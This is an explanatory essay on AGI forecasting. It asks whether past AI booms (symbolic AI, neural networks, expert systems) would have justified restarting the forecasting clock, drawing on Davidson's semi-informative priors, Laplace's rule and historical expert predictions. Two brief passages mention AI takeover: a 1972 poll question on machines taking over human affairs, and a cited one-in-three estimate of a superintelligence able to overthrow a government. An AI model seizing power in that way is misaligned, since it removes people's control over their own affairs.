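# Earlier AI booms that looked like new eras, and whether they would have justified restarting the AGI clock

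## What does it mean to restart the clock on AGI, and what would justify it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Researchers have pursued it since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of artificial intelligence, and they have not yet built it. Some forecasters estimate when it will arrive from how long people have been trying and how long comparable projects have taken, without considering how good current systems are or what they still lack. This method is called the outside view.

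A forecaster who reasons this way needs a start date from which to count the years of failure. The obvious choice is 1956. Others prefer to count from the rise of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, which has dominated the field since about 2012. Moving the start date forward to a recent breakthrough is called restarting the clock. The earlier failures then no longer count against AGI, so the forecast has it arriving sooner. But some earlier breakthroughs in AI also looked like the start of a new era. The case for restarting the clock in 2012 is weak if it would have worked just as well in 1960 or 1985.

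### The booms and the winters

An AI boom is a period of fast-rising money, staff and expectations in AI. There have been five that matter here, two of them running alongside others:

- 1956 to 1973: symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate explicit symbols by rules written by people.
- 1958 to 1969: the first neural networks, programs of many simple connected units that learn the strengths of their connections from examples.
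- 1980 to 1988: expert systems, which apply hand-written if-then rules taken from human specialists to a narrow problem. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, belongs to the same years.
- 1986 to the mid-1990s: a second wave of neural networks, after researchers popularised a practical way to train networks with more than one layer of adjustable connections.
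- 2012 to now: deep learning.

The dates of these booms are approximate. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, put the peak of AI hype at 1956 to 1973. The dates for the expert systems boom are based on the AI industry's growth from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, as reported in the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

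An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and confidence after a boom. The phrase dates from 1984, near the height of the expert-system boom, when senior researchers on a conference panel warned that inflated expectations could end in disaster. Historians disagree about whether the 1970s were a winter. Muehlhauser found that some histories date one from about 1973, when the US defence research agency DARPA reduced its AI funding and a report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. But the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, in his own history, calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". The evidence for the later slump is clearer. According to a history in Communications of the ACM, combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from a peak in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and recovered fully only in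 the early 2010s.

### Laplace's rule

The arithmetic behind the outside view goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the N days so far. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the outset. Updating on N sunrises then gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2) that the sun rises tomorrow. The plain frequency, N out of N, would make the sunrise certain, which is absurd after only three days. Laplace's formula gives the same result as adding two earlier days to the count, one with a sunrise and one without, and then taking the frequency.

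The same rule applies to a run of failures. By 2020 the field had gone 64 years without AGI, so the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance within the next 16 years.

Davidson (2021) worked through this calculation for Open Philanthropy in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* and rejected it. Laplace's rule gives the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and 91% within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the arbitrary choice of a year as the unit of time. It rises to 99% if the unit is a month and falls to 83% if the unit is two years.

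In the discussion under *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, where Davidson posted a summary, a reader defended Laplace's rule. The reader pointed out that the Dartmouth participants were very optimistic themselves, and that counting in days or years hardly matters once decades have passed. Davidson agreed about the later decades but not the early ones. Even in a list of unusually quick and dramatic technical advances, he replied, the average time to reach a milestone was over fifty years, and the list left out all the projects that failed. He also argued that the rule's early optimism makes a forecaster too pessimistic later. If a forecaster starts with 80% of their belief on Laplace's rule and 20% on AGI being impossible, the failures up to 2020 raise "impossible" above 90%, because the rule gave such high odds of early success.

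### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson's repair keeps Laplace's machinery and exposes four choices hidden inside it.

The first-trial probability is the chance of AGI that a forecaster gives to the first year after the start date. Laplace's rule sets it at one half. Davidson looked for a more sensible value in the record of other hard projects. Eleven ambitious technologies and scientific advances had a median completion time of 75 years, and notable mathematical conjectures are resolved at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year. He used these and two other comparisons to settle on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure, though he called each argument "fairly weak".

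The number of virtual successes determines how fast the estimate drops as failures accumulate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example in which the yearly chance starts at 1/100 and a hundred failures follow. With one virtual success, the chance falls to 1/200, but with ten, which expresses great confidence in the starting figure, it falls only to 1/110. Davidson mostly uses one virtual success.

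A trial is one attempt, which can be defined as a calendar year, a 1% increase in the total years of work that researchers have put in, or a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. The start date is the fourth input.

With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of success in the next year after n failed years is 1/(N + n). The chance that the next year fails is therefore (N + n − 1)/(N + n), the chance that the year after it fails too is (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. Multiply k of these together and nearly everything cancels, which leaves

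**chance of AGI in the next k years = k / (N + n + k − 1)**

Davidson's central case uses N = 300, n = 64 years without AGI from 1956 to 2020, and k = 16 years to 2036, which gives a 16/379, or 4.2%, probability of AGI by 2036. With N = 2, the probability is 20%, the same as under Laplace's rule of succession.

The model treats AI research as a series of lottery tickets, though research plainly doesn't work that way. A commenter on the forum copy, *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, objected that there is no clear "first trial" to assign a probability to, and called the framework useless. Davidson's defence is that the same mathematics describes a spread of belief about how much total effort AGI will take, which can be reasonable even if the story about trials is false. The framework also deliberately leaves out evidence of how close AI has come. In 2021 Davidson thought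 this made its near-term figures too high, but someone impressed by the progress since then would adjust them upward. The framework can still serve as a check on other methods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that forecasts built from technical detail may all share the same errors, and this one draws on different evidence.

### What a later start date changes

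Davidson defines the start date, which he calls the "regime start-time", as a time such that failure before it is very weak evidence about the chance of success after it. A regime here is a period in which the yearly chance of AGI is roughly constant. Failure is evidence of difficulty only if success was possible. If no one could have built AGI in 1970 because some necessary ingredient did not exist, then the failure to build it that year is not evidence of how hard the problem is once the ingredient exists.

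Besides 1956, Davidson considers starting the clock in 1945, the date he gives for the first digital computer, and in 1650, roughly when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. He also considers 2000. By then, he estimates, a billion dollars could for the first time buy machines capable of 10^15 basic arithmetic operations per second, which is his colleague Joseph Carlsmith's median estimate of what it would take to match the human brain on cognitive tasks. The argument for 2000 therefore rests on affordable hardware, not on the success of deep learning, which came later.

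His results for the chance of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020, with each calendar year as one trial:

| First-trial probability | Start 1650 | Start 1945 | Start 1956 | Start 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 3.7% | 11% | 12% | 19% |
| 1/100 | 3.3% | 8.4% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 2.3% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/1000 | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

At Davidson's central figure of 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 adds about half a percentage point. At 1/1000 the change is too small to show after rounding. Restarting the clock sets n, the number of failed years, back to zero, so the yearly chance rises from 1/(N + n) to 1/N, a factor of 1 + n/N. Removing 64 failures multiplies it by 1.2 if N is 300, by 2.3 if N is 50, and by 33 under Laplace's rule. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries would barely lower their estimate after six decades of failure, so ignoring those decades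 makes little difference.

That would make the dispute rather minor, except for two things. The first is that people who restart the clock seldom keep the same first-trial probability. Those who think deep learning opened a new regime usually also think AGI is easier within it. Moving from a first-trial probability of 1/300 and a 1956 start to 1/50 and a 2000 start raises the forecast from 4.2% to 19%. Most of that increase comes from the new probability, but the new start date makes the higher probability seem permissible, because the failures before 2000 no longer count against it.

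The effect of restarting the clock also depends on what counts as a trial. Researcher numbers and computation have grown so fast that counting trials in those units gives many more failures since 1956, so ignoring those failures changes the estimate more. With trials counted in researcher-years, moving the start to 2000 raises Davidson's central estimate from 8% to 10% and his high estimate from 15% to 25%.

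A forecaster can also give the old years partial weight. In his central forecast, Davidson puts 85% of the weight on a 1956 start date and 15% on 2000; in his high-end forecast, he puts 80% on 2000. He also tests a start date of 5000 BC, arguing that people have always wanted to automate their work, but discounts the ancient years by weighting each according to the world's population at the time or how fast the economy or technology was growing. This reduces seven thousand years to the equivalent of 139 to 220 modern ones. Restarting the clock takes such a discount to its limit by giving the earlier years zero weight, which is a strong claim to make about the 1960s and needs a strong reason.

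### Six tests for a restart

One argument for a start date in the deep learning era comes from Davidson himself. In one of his own variants, he supposes that developers would have to run a brain-sized system for at least two weeks to fix its bugs. That takes about 10^21 operations, which moves the start date to within a few years of 2020, when the language model GPT-3 used about 300 times as many.

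The blogger Scott Alexander counts from deep learning more directly in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a reply to people who think AGI needs another conceptual breakthrough. He applies Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. He dates modern deep learning to 2010 and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to 2017. Writing in 2026, he therefore expects the next advance on the scale of the transformer in about nine years, with a 25% chance of it within three, and the next on the scale of deep learning in about sixteen, with a 25% chance of it within five. This is the formula above with N = 1, the setting at which the start date matters most. Alexander is forecasting the next breakthrough rather than AGI itself, but he makes the same choice of clock by leaving out the decades before 2010.

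There is no standard list of what a breakthrough must show to justify restarting the clock. The six tests below draw on the reasons these writers give or assume, and on the mistakes Muehlhauser found in older forecasts.

1. *Better results on many tasks.* Most definitions of AGI bundle together separate abilities, such as vision, language, planning and social skill, and Davidson observes that progress on one need not imply progress on the rest. A boom should therefore bring gains on many unlike tasks. Some researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human intelligence, and one showpiece was all they asked for.

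2. *One general method.* The gains should come from the same technique applied again and again, without fresh hand-work for each task. Alexander's chronology depends on this. He treats all current chatbots as descendants of a few common ancestors and expects AGI to share at least the older ones, neural networks and probably deep learning.

3. *Predictable returns to inputs.* More computation, data or staff should buy better performance at a rate that people can measure beforehand. In deep learning the evidence takes the form of scaling laws, measured formulas that relate a model's error to the computation, data and size used to train it. Astral Codex Ten rests its forecast on the observation that language models still turn scale into results.

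4. *Fast-growing and sufficient inputs.* Growth was quick in the years before Davidson wrote: peer-reviewed AI papers increased by 11.4% a year on average over two decades, and spending on computation for the largest training runs rose more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. But a small quantity can grow fast and remain small. The case for 2000 concerns the level, whether there was enough computing to do what a brain does, and a boom has to meet that condition as well.

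5. *Revenue from use.* Customers should be paying for what the systems do, as distinct from governments and investors paying for what they might do later. Davidson's reason is practical. He thinks a $100 billion training run is plausible only if earlier investment has already shown economically fruitful results, so without revenue the growth in the fourth test stops.

6. *Expert expectation of AGI.* Informed people should expect AGI itself and not only useful products. Muehlhauser draws this line when he concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow commercial programs. Davidson, in the discussion of his summary, granted that the optimism around Dartmouth is some reason for a higher first-trial probability. As for the present, Forethought's *Broad Timelines* reports that the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years until AGI to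 about 5 within a five-year window, though experts still disagree widely.

The first four tests deserve more weight because they directly address whether researchers now have something their predecessors lacked. Sufficient inputs probably matter most, since the lack of a necessary input is the clearest reason to disregard an old failure. Revenue and expert opinion are indirect evidence, because a narrow product can sell very well and experts can talk one another into mistaken views. Passing all six tests would make it reasonable to discount the earlier decades heavily, but would not prove that they carry no information. The size of the discount is still a matter of judgement.

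### Judging each boom by what people knew

A useful way to judge an earlier boom is to ask whether a careful person at the time, applying the six tests to the evidence then available, would have restarted the clock. Judging it by whether AGI followed doesn't help a forecaster, who has to assess the current boom before its outcome is known. If the tests would have justified a restart for a boom that later stalled, they are too lenient, and a pass for deep learning means less.

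Hindsight is hard to keep out, even for people who are trying. Davidson meant his first-trial probability to reflect what was reasonable before AI research began, but he conceded that knowing about the later failure may have lowered it. Muehlhauser, who judged the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI largely correct, asked himself whether it would have convinced him at the time. He guessed that it would have, if he had read it, but he acknowledged that he might have deferred to the experts who dismissed Dreyfus, or never have opened a critique of computer science by a philosopher of Dreyfus's school.

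The best-informed experts of the time could also favor a different approach from the one that eventually worked. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant at Dartmouth, expected heuristic programming, the symbolic approach, to produce remarkable advances within ten or twenty years. He expected nothing spectacular for a decade or two from attempts to imitate the brain's neurons, though he thought this research was important in the long run. A forecaster who followed Shannon would have had good reason to look for the new era in symbolic AI.

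Each piece of evidence therefore needs a date, because forecasters can be judged only on what was available to them. Anyone forecasting after 1965 has to take Dreyfus's critique into account, whether or not they would have liked it, but the Lighthill report of 1973 can't count against a forecaster of 1965. Dates also matter when comparing the present boom with earlier ones. Deep learning has had about fourteen years since 2012 to build a record, while symbolic AI had had nine by 1965, so part of any difference between them may come only from assessing deep learning at a later stage.

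## Did researchers in the earlier booms expect human-level AI soon?

Several founders of symbolic AI wrote that they expected human-level machines within a few decades. Most senior researchers in the expert-system boom of the 1980s did not expect them soon. So the two booms get different results on the sixth test, expert expectation of AGI, though the evidence for each is incomplete. There is very little evidence of what researchers expected during the neural-network booms.

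### The founders' forecasts

Later writers often quote the early forecasts without context, so Muehlhauser read the original texts. Three men made most of the famous forecasts: Herbert Simon, who wrote an early theorem-proving program with Allen Newell; Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at MIT; and I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Date given |
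|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon | A computer is world chess champion and writes music that critics value | 1967 |
| 1957 | Simon | Machines handle the same range of problems as the human mind | "a visible future" |
| 1959 | Good | A "really useful artificial brain", which then designs better ones | 1972 to 1989 |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 |
| 1961 | Minsky | Machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" | "within our lifetime" |
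| 1962 | Good | Machines take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 |
| 1965 | Good | A machine far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity | By 2000, more likely than not |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | "within a generation" |
| 1970 | Good | The same machine as in 1965 | 1984 to 2004 |

These statements vary a good deal in strength. Simon set a ten-year deadline for particular feats but gave no date for his claim about the whole range of human problems. Minsky's 1961 sentence is hedged with "may". He was 33 then and lived until 2016, so "our lifetime" covered 55 years in his case. His 1967 statement is bolder and implies a date in the 1990s.

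Good explained his reasoning most fully. In 1962 he argued that the hard part would be matching the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby and only a million of those years went into the human form. Getting from the lizard to the baby would then be mostly a matter of money, and a "baby Newton" would cost only a few per cent more. He estimated the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1959 he predicted that the machine was 20 years away, and in 1970 he predicted that it was 24 years away.

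People most often quote Simon's 1960 remark that machines would within twenty years be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". In the surrounding passage, he was using comparative advantage to work out which jobs people would still hold in 1980. By this economic principle, people keep the jobs where machines outdo them least, even if machines can do every job. He expected people to keep some manual work, some face-to-face services and some kinds of problem solving, and to be only "somewhat less involved" in the daily work of organisations. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had anything like AGI in mind.

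That doubt seems half right. AGI has to match people at no greater cost, and Simon thought employers would still find people better value for some thinking jobs. But he made the technical claim more than once. In 1960 he also predicted that the technical capability to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations" would take "much less than 25 years", according to Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*.

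### How many of their colleagues agreed?

Simon and Newell published their 1957 predictions in an operations research journal the next year. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected that they were magnificent but "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell replied that they wanted leaders to prepare for developments "only a decade off". Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, argues that such statements also helped persuade the US defence research agency, then called ARPA, to fund AI generously. If so, the forecasts helped raise money, whether or not Simon and Newell intended that, which is a reason to discount them somewhat.

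Other well-placed people were more skeptical. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky and John McCarthy, who soon afterwards founded Stanford's AI project, tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to be more optimistic. Minsky offered to bet that computers would eventually read handwriting faster than people. Pierce asked, "Will I live so long?" Shannon wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever came. J. C. R. Licklider, who later directed ARPA's computing office, reported in 1960 that an Air Force study group expected machines to do little independent thinking of military value before 1980. He added that the wait might be 10 years or 500.

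Most early AI papers gave no forecast, and optimists may have been more eager to publish one. Muehlhauser guesses that he could have come to share the optimism if he had spent less than 15 hours studying the field, mostly with people like Simon and Minsky. He thinks that with more than 40 hours he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, especially after Dreyfus's critique appeared in 1965. But a forecaster then had less reason to distrust experts, because the large studies of how badly experts predict came decades later.

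### The Life article of 1970

The most extreme forecast of the period is probably not genuine. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted Minsky as promising a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. According to the quotation, the machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and it would be a genius a few months after it began to educate itself. Darrach wrote that other researchers found this a little wishful and commonly asked for 15 years.

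Minsky denied the quotation when he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he called it "made up" and recalled agreeing with McCarthy that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. He may have remembered his earlier views as more cautious than they were, since Muehlhauser found no such remark from McCarthy before 1977 and no endorsement of it by Minsky before 1981.

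The evidence against the reporter goes beyond Minsky's word. Darrach described watching the robot, Shakey, roll down a corridor at about four miles an hour, look into a series of rooms and push a ramp against a platform to reach a block. But Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said the team was changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything to him. Darrach thought the robot could explore the moon for months unaided, while Daniel Crevier's history of AI reports that it could barely manage a straight corridor. Darrach also misspelled Shakey's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

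Minsky had an interest in denying the remark, and he had said something similar in 1967. But the reporter seems to have invented a demonstration, so we can't trust the quotation or the account of unnamed colleagues who wanted 15 years. Minsky's own sentence from 1967 is a more reliable record of what he believed.

### The survey of 1972

Researchers in general were more cautious than the field's founders. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Asked when a computing system would show adult human-level intelligence, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said later than that. If the answers in the middle group were evenly spread, the median respondent expected to wait about 40 years, until around 2013.

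Muehlhauser takes the percentages from *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973). Firschein and his colleagues themselves called machines "still remote" from intelligence as complex as human thought. But when respondents were asked about machines ultimately taking over human affairs, only about half of those who answered called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

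The poll has weaknesses. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* points out that Michie gave hardly any detail of the method, and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. No one seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. AI Impacts writes that almost all respondents expected human-level systems to take more than twenty years, which fits the 27% only if most of that group chose exactly twenty years.

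The poll's timing is a bigger problem for a comparison with the present, because it came at the very end of the boom, six years after an official report had led the US government to cancel its funding for machine translation. The same people might have given earlier dates in 1963, but Muehlhauser knows of no poll before this one, and of none after it until 2005.

### The 1980s

Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was about useful narrow programs, partly because a collection of published forecasts of human-level AI contains only three from 1971 to 1992. Two are by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one is by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match their estimates for the human brain, an argument that had little to do with expert systems. The true number of forecasts may be higher, since Muehlhauser came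 across some that the compilers had missed and suspects that there are many more. He also thinks people with different social networks might have found quite different ones.

Researchers' comments to the press fit his view. In 1982 an article in Fortune opened with the question of whether AI stood "on the threshold of a breakthrough", then dealt mostly with how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. Patrick Winston of MIT told the magazine he worried about "romantic expectations" that would end in disappointment, as they had before. In a second article two years later, Minsky and Roger Schank of Yale argued that expert systems used programming techniques about twenty years old, which cheaper computers had made practical.

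Schank raised the same worry at the main American AI conference of 1984, on the panel that spread the phrase "AI winter". *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) gives the transcript. Drew McDermott, the moderator, described a worst case for the next five years in which the Pentagon's computing programme collapses, Japan's Fifth Generation project achieves nothing, every start-up fails and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He didn't think this or even a milder version was likely.

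Schank was gloomier about the science. Ten years earlier he had told a colleague that he could reach his goals in ten years. He had not, and he now thought fifty might not be enough. He told the audience that the field was "nowhere near the solution". John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had worked on the expert system R1, thought customers were fairly realistic too. People he met might believe in principle that computers could do almost anything, but none of them expected a program to replace them at their own job within weeks.

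Some statements from those years point the other way:

- B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State, another panellist, recalled that only five years earlier AI people had gone around talking about how they would "clone the human mind".
- Schank described a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert systems because he thought they already held everything a person knows.
- In 1983 the AI researcher Joseph Weizenbaum, whose review Garvey describes, complained that the claims for Japan's project were nearly identical to those of Simon and Newell in 1958.
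- The economist Robin Hanson has recalled leaving graduate school in physics in 1984 because human-level AI seemed feasible soon.

None of this overturns Muehlhauser's finding. Chandrasekaran was describing the period around 1979, before most of the money arrived. The developer was not an expert, and Hanson was then a newcomer. Weizenbaum's complaint fits the finding least well, but he was attacking a book that talked up the Japanese threat, and a government's stated ambition is a poor guide to what its researchers privately expected. People certainly talked about human-level AI around the time of the expert-system boom, but the talk came more from investors, newcomers and promoters than from the most experienced people, several of whom were trying to discourage it.

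There is less evidence about what researchers expected during the neural-network booms. Shannon was sympathetic to the first wave but expected little from it soon. Much of the second wave fell between 1971 and 1992, and neither Moravec nor Waltz based a forecast on it. A forecaster who required positive evidence that experts expected human-level AI soon would not have found it in either wave.

### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

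Some prominent forecasters now give shorter dates than Simon, Minsky or Good ever published. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Dwarkesh Patel interviews AI researchers on his podcast but is not a researcher. His main argument is that AI will soon match the best people at AI research and then speed up its own development. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and in 2025 he told the Limitless Podcast that the chance of AGI by 2040 was 60%.

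Researchers now disagree over a range of forecasts that would have looked very optimistic in 1972. In 2025, Ege Erdil appeared in a podcast episode entitled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. In November 2026 he debated Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster with much shorter timelines. Patel summarised their positions in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil's median date for full automation is now 2040. He gives about a 20% chance that AI improving AI will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, puts the chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three if nothing slows development.

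Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models, reports in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) that top researchers in industry often tell him AI will be better than them at their jobs in a few years. He suspects that they are generalising from the huge gains they see in software engineering. He expects those gains to make experiments much easier, but not to make the models dramatically different in nature. The founders of AI generalised in a similar way when they took chess for the core of intelligence, though engineering involves a much wider range of tasks than chess.

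All these people are prominent and chose to speak publicly, so it is fairer to compare them with Simon and Minsky than with Michie's 67 respondents. Erdil's forecast is among the later ones in this group, but his median is still 14 years away, compared with roughly forty years for the median respondent in 1972.

### How well expert expectation separates the booms

Expert expectations about AGI clearly distinguish deep learning from the expert systems of the 1980s, but distinguish it much less from symbolic AI. In 1962, someone could have named Simon and Good as serious people who expected AGI within twenty years, and cited Minsky for a vaguer expectation.

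The direction in which people revise their forecasts is a better sign. Good predicted later dates for his machine as he watched the field. McCarthy, by Moravec's account, set out in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade, and by 1977 he was saying "five to 500 years". Erdil and Patel have instead shortened their forecasts, and Erdil started out as a sceptic. A forecast that a sceptic shortens after seeing results is better evidence than a date that a founder announces at the outset.

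But this sign came too late to help in the 1960s. Good's date had not changed by 1962, and his retreat from it became visible only around 1970. Today's revisions are also not independent of one another. Patel changed his mind during three months of debating the question with other people, and a view can spread through a small group faster than the evidence for it.

The need for funding can also lead people to overstate what they expect. Moravec remembered that researchers who had promised ARPA too much felt unable to promise less in the next proposal, "so they promised more", and companies raising money on the prospect of AGI face a similar temptation. Passing this test should therefore add only a little to the case for restarting the clock. A failure is more informative, because in 1984 people who stood to gain from high expectations were arguing against them.

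## Would the symbolic AI of the 1960s have passed the tests?

By 1965 programs could prove theorems in logic, solve calculus problems, play strong checkers and answer algebra questions written in English. Almost none of this existed ten years earlier. A forecaster who restarted the clock then would have taken 1956 as year one. The case for doing so was fairly good on several of the six tests, but weak on whether the inputs were sufficient, which is probably the most important one.

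### How the programs worked

Newell and Simon wrote the Logic Theorist with the programmer Clifford Shaw and had it working by 1956. It searched for proofs in elementary symbolic logic by working backwards from the theorem it had to prove. It looked for an axiom or an earlier theorem from which that theorem would follow. If a step was missing, that step became a new problem to solve. Rules of thumb, which the researchers called heuristics, kept the program from trying every possible step.

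Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, gave their program, the Logic Theorist, the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics, and then had it try to prove 52 of the book's theorems in order. It proved 38. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, and a few took between 15 and 45 minutes. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, it found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85. But its success depended heavily on what was in its memory. It proved theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds with the earlier theorems stored, failed without them, and took fifteen minutes when given one helpful theorem as a hint.

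The same three men built the General Problem Solver (GPS) to separate the method of solving a problem from its subject. Users had to supply a starting state, a goal, a set of rules for changing one state into another, and a table showing which rules reduce which kinds of difference. GPS then repeatedly compared the current state with the goal, picked a difference, looked up a rule that reduces it and applied the rule. If the rule didn't apply to the current state, GPS first worked on the subgoal of reaching a state where it did.

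One of its standard problems in logic was to turn "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R":

1. GPS compares the two statements and finds that R is on the wrong side. The table links a difference in order to the rule that "A and B" can become "B and A". Applying it gives "(if not P then Q) and R".
2. The right-hand sides now match. On the left there is an "if–then" where the goal has an "or". GPS tries one rule for changing connectives, finds that it doesn't fit an "if–then" statement, and drops it. Another rule turns "if not A then B" into "A or B", which gives "(P or Q) and R".
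3. The only remaining difference is the order of P and Q. GPS swaps them and gets "(Q or P) and R".
4. It compares once more, finds no difference and stops.

The same loop could solve the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a two-person boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. Here the states are the positions of the people and the boat, the rules are boat trips, and the difference is the number of people still on the wrong side.

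Other programs took on tasks that people associated with education or talent:

- Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM looked ahead through possible moves and scored the resulting positions on features such as the number of pieces on each side. It adjusted the weight of each feature from experience, and it beat a former Connecticut champion.
- James Slagle's SAINT (1961) solved integrals in symbolic form. It checked each problem against a list of standard integrals and otherwise tried substitutions that might turn it into easier ones. Slagle gave it 86 problems, most of them from MIT's freshman examinations, and it solved 84.
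- Thomas Evans's ANALOGY, from 1963, answered intelligence-test questions of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these five?" It worked out rules that would turn A into B, then chose the answer for which a similar rule worked best on C.
- Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT (1964) solved algebra problems in English. One problem said that Tom's customers number twice the square of 20% of his advertisements, and that he runs 45 advertisements. STUDENT matched the sentences against stored patterns, turned them into equations and got 162.

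### What a forecaster could see in 1965

This list is varied, and it would have passed the first test, which requires better results on many tasks. The tasks differed from each other more than chess and checkers do, and several were hard for most adults. But they all had exact rules, and few involved seeing, hearing or moving.

The second test, one general method, is harder to score. GPS was an explicit attempt at such a method. All these programs manipulated symbols, and most searched through possibilities. But each also depended on knowledge its author put in by hand. SAINT's stock of integrals didn't help with geometric analogies, and even GPS needed a new table for each new subject.

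There was also doubt about whether the shared method was responsible for the results. Newell and his colleagues argued that it was, because the main alternative they considered, exhaustive search, would have taken hundreds or thousands of years on theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. But as Dreyfus pointed out in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the logician Hao Wang then wrote a program that proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes without heuristics. It used a systematic procedure suited to that branch of logic. Wang's result suggested that a good mathematical analysis of one problem could beat a general method, which weakened the case for trying to reach AGI by extending that method.

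The National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999) shows that money and staff grew quickly. The Rockefeller Foundation supported the Dartmouth workshop with a grant of $7,500. When McCarthy and Minsky started their project at MIT the following year, they asked for a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. In 1962 ARPA opened an office for computing research. It funded MIT's Project MAC, which had $2.3 million a year and few specific objectives. The project spent about a third of that on AI, or roughly $770,000 a year at one university, a hundred times the Dartmouth grant. McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford became the third major one, alongside MIT and Carnegie Tech, and ARPA increased the Stanford laboratory's budget in 1965. A fourth followed at the Stanford Research Institute in 1966. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world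 combined, according to *Communications of the ACM*, though AI was a small part of military spending on computing.

Computers improved too. The machine that ran the Logic Theorist performed about 15,000 operations a second and held about half a million bits, counting its slower drum storage. By 1964 the fastest computer on the market, the CDC 6600, performed about three million operations a second. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, reported that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and expected this to continue for a decade.

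The fourth test requires sufficient computing power as well as growth, and sufficiency was doubtful. The CDC 6600 was about 300 million times too slow, according to the estimate of the brain's computing power behind Davidson's 2000 start date. No one had that estimate in 1965, but Shannon had published a cruder comparison in 1963, which Muehlhauser reproduces. Shannon estimated that the brain had ten billion neurons and the largest simulated networks had a few thousand. Closing a gap of a few million times by doubling every year takes about 22 years, so a forecaster who trusted both figures would have expected enough hardware in the mid-1980s. Shannon added that nobody would know how to connect the parts.

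Symbolic researchers could reply that they were copying reasoning, not neurons, and might need far less computing power. The Logic Theorist was some evidence for this, since it did a logician's work on a very slow computer. But it was evidence only about logic, and nobody had shown that understanding a sentence or recognising a face would take so little computing power.

The boom did worse on the test of predictable returns to inputs. Newell and his colleagues found that the time needed for a proof rose sharply, perhaps exponentially, with each extra step. This partly measured the returns to computing power, but it gave little reason to expect much from a faster machine. No one could say how much better a program would become with ten times the computing power or ten more programmers.

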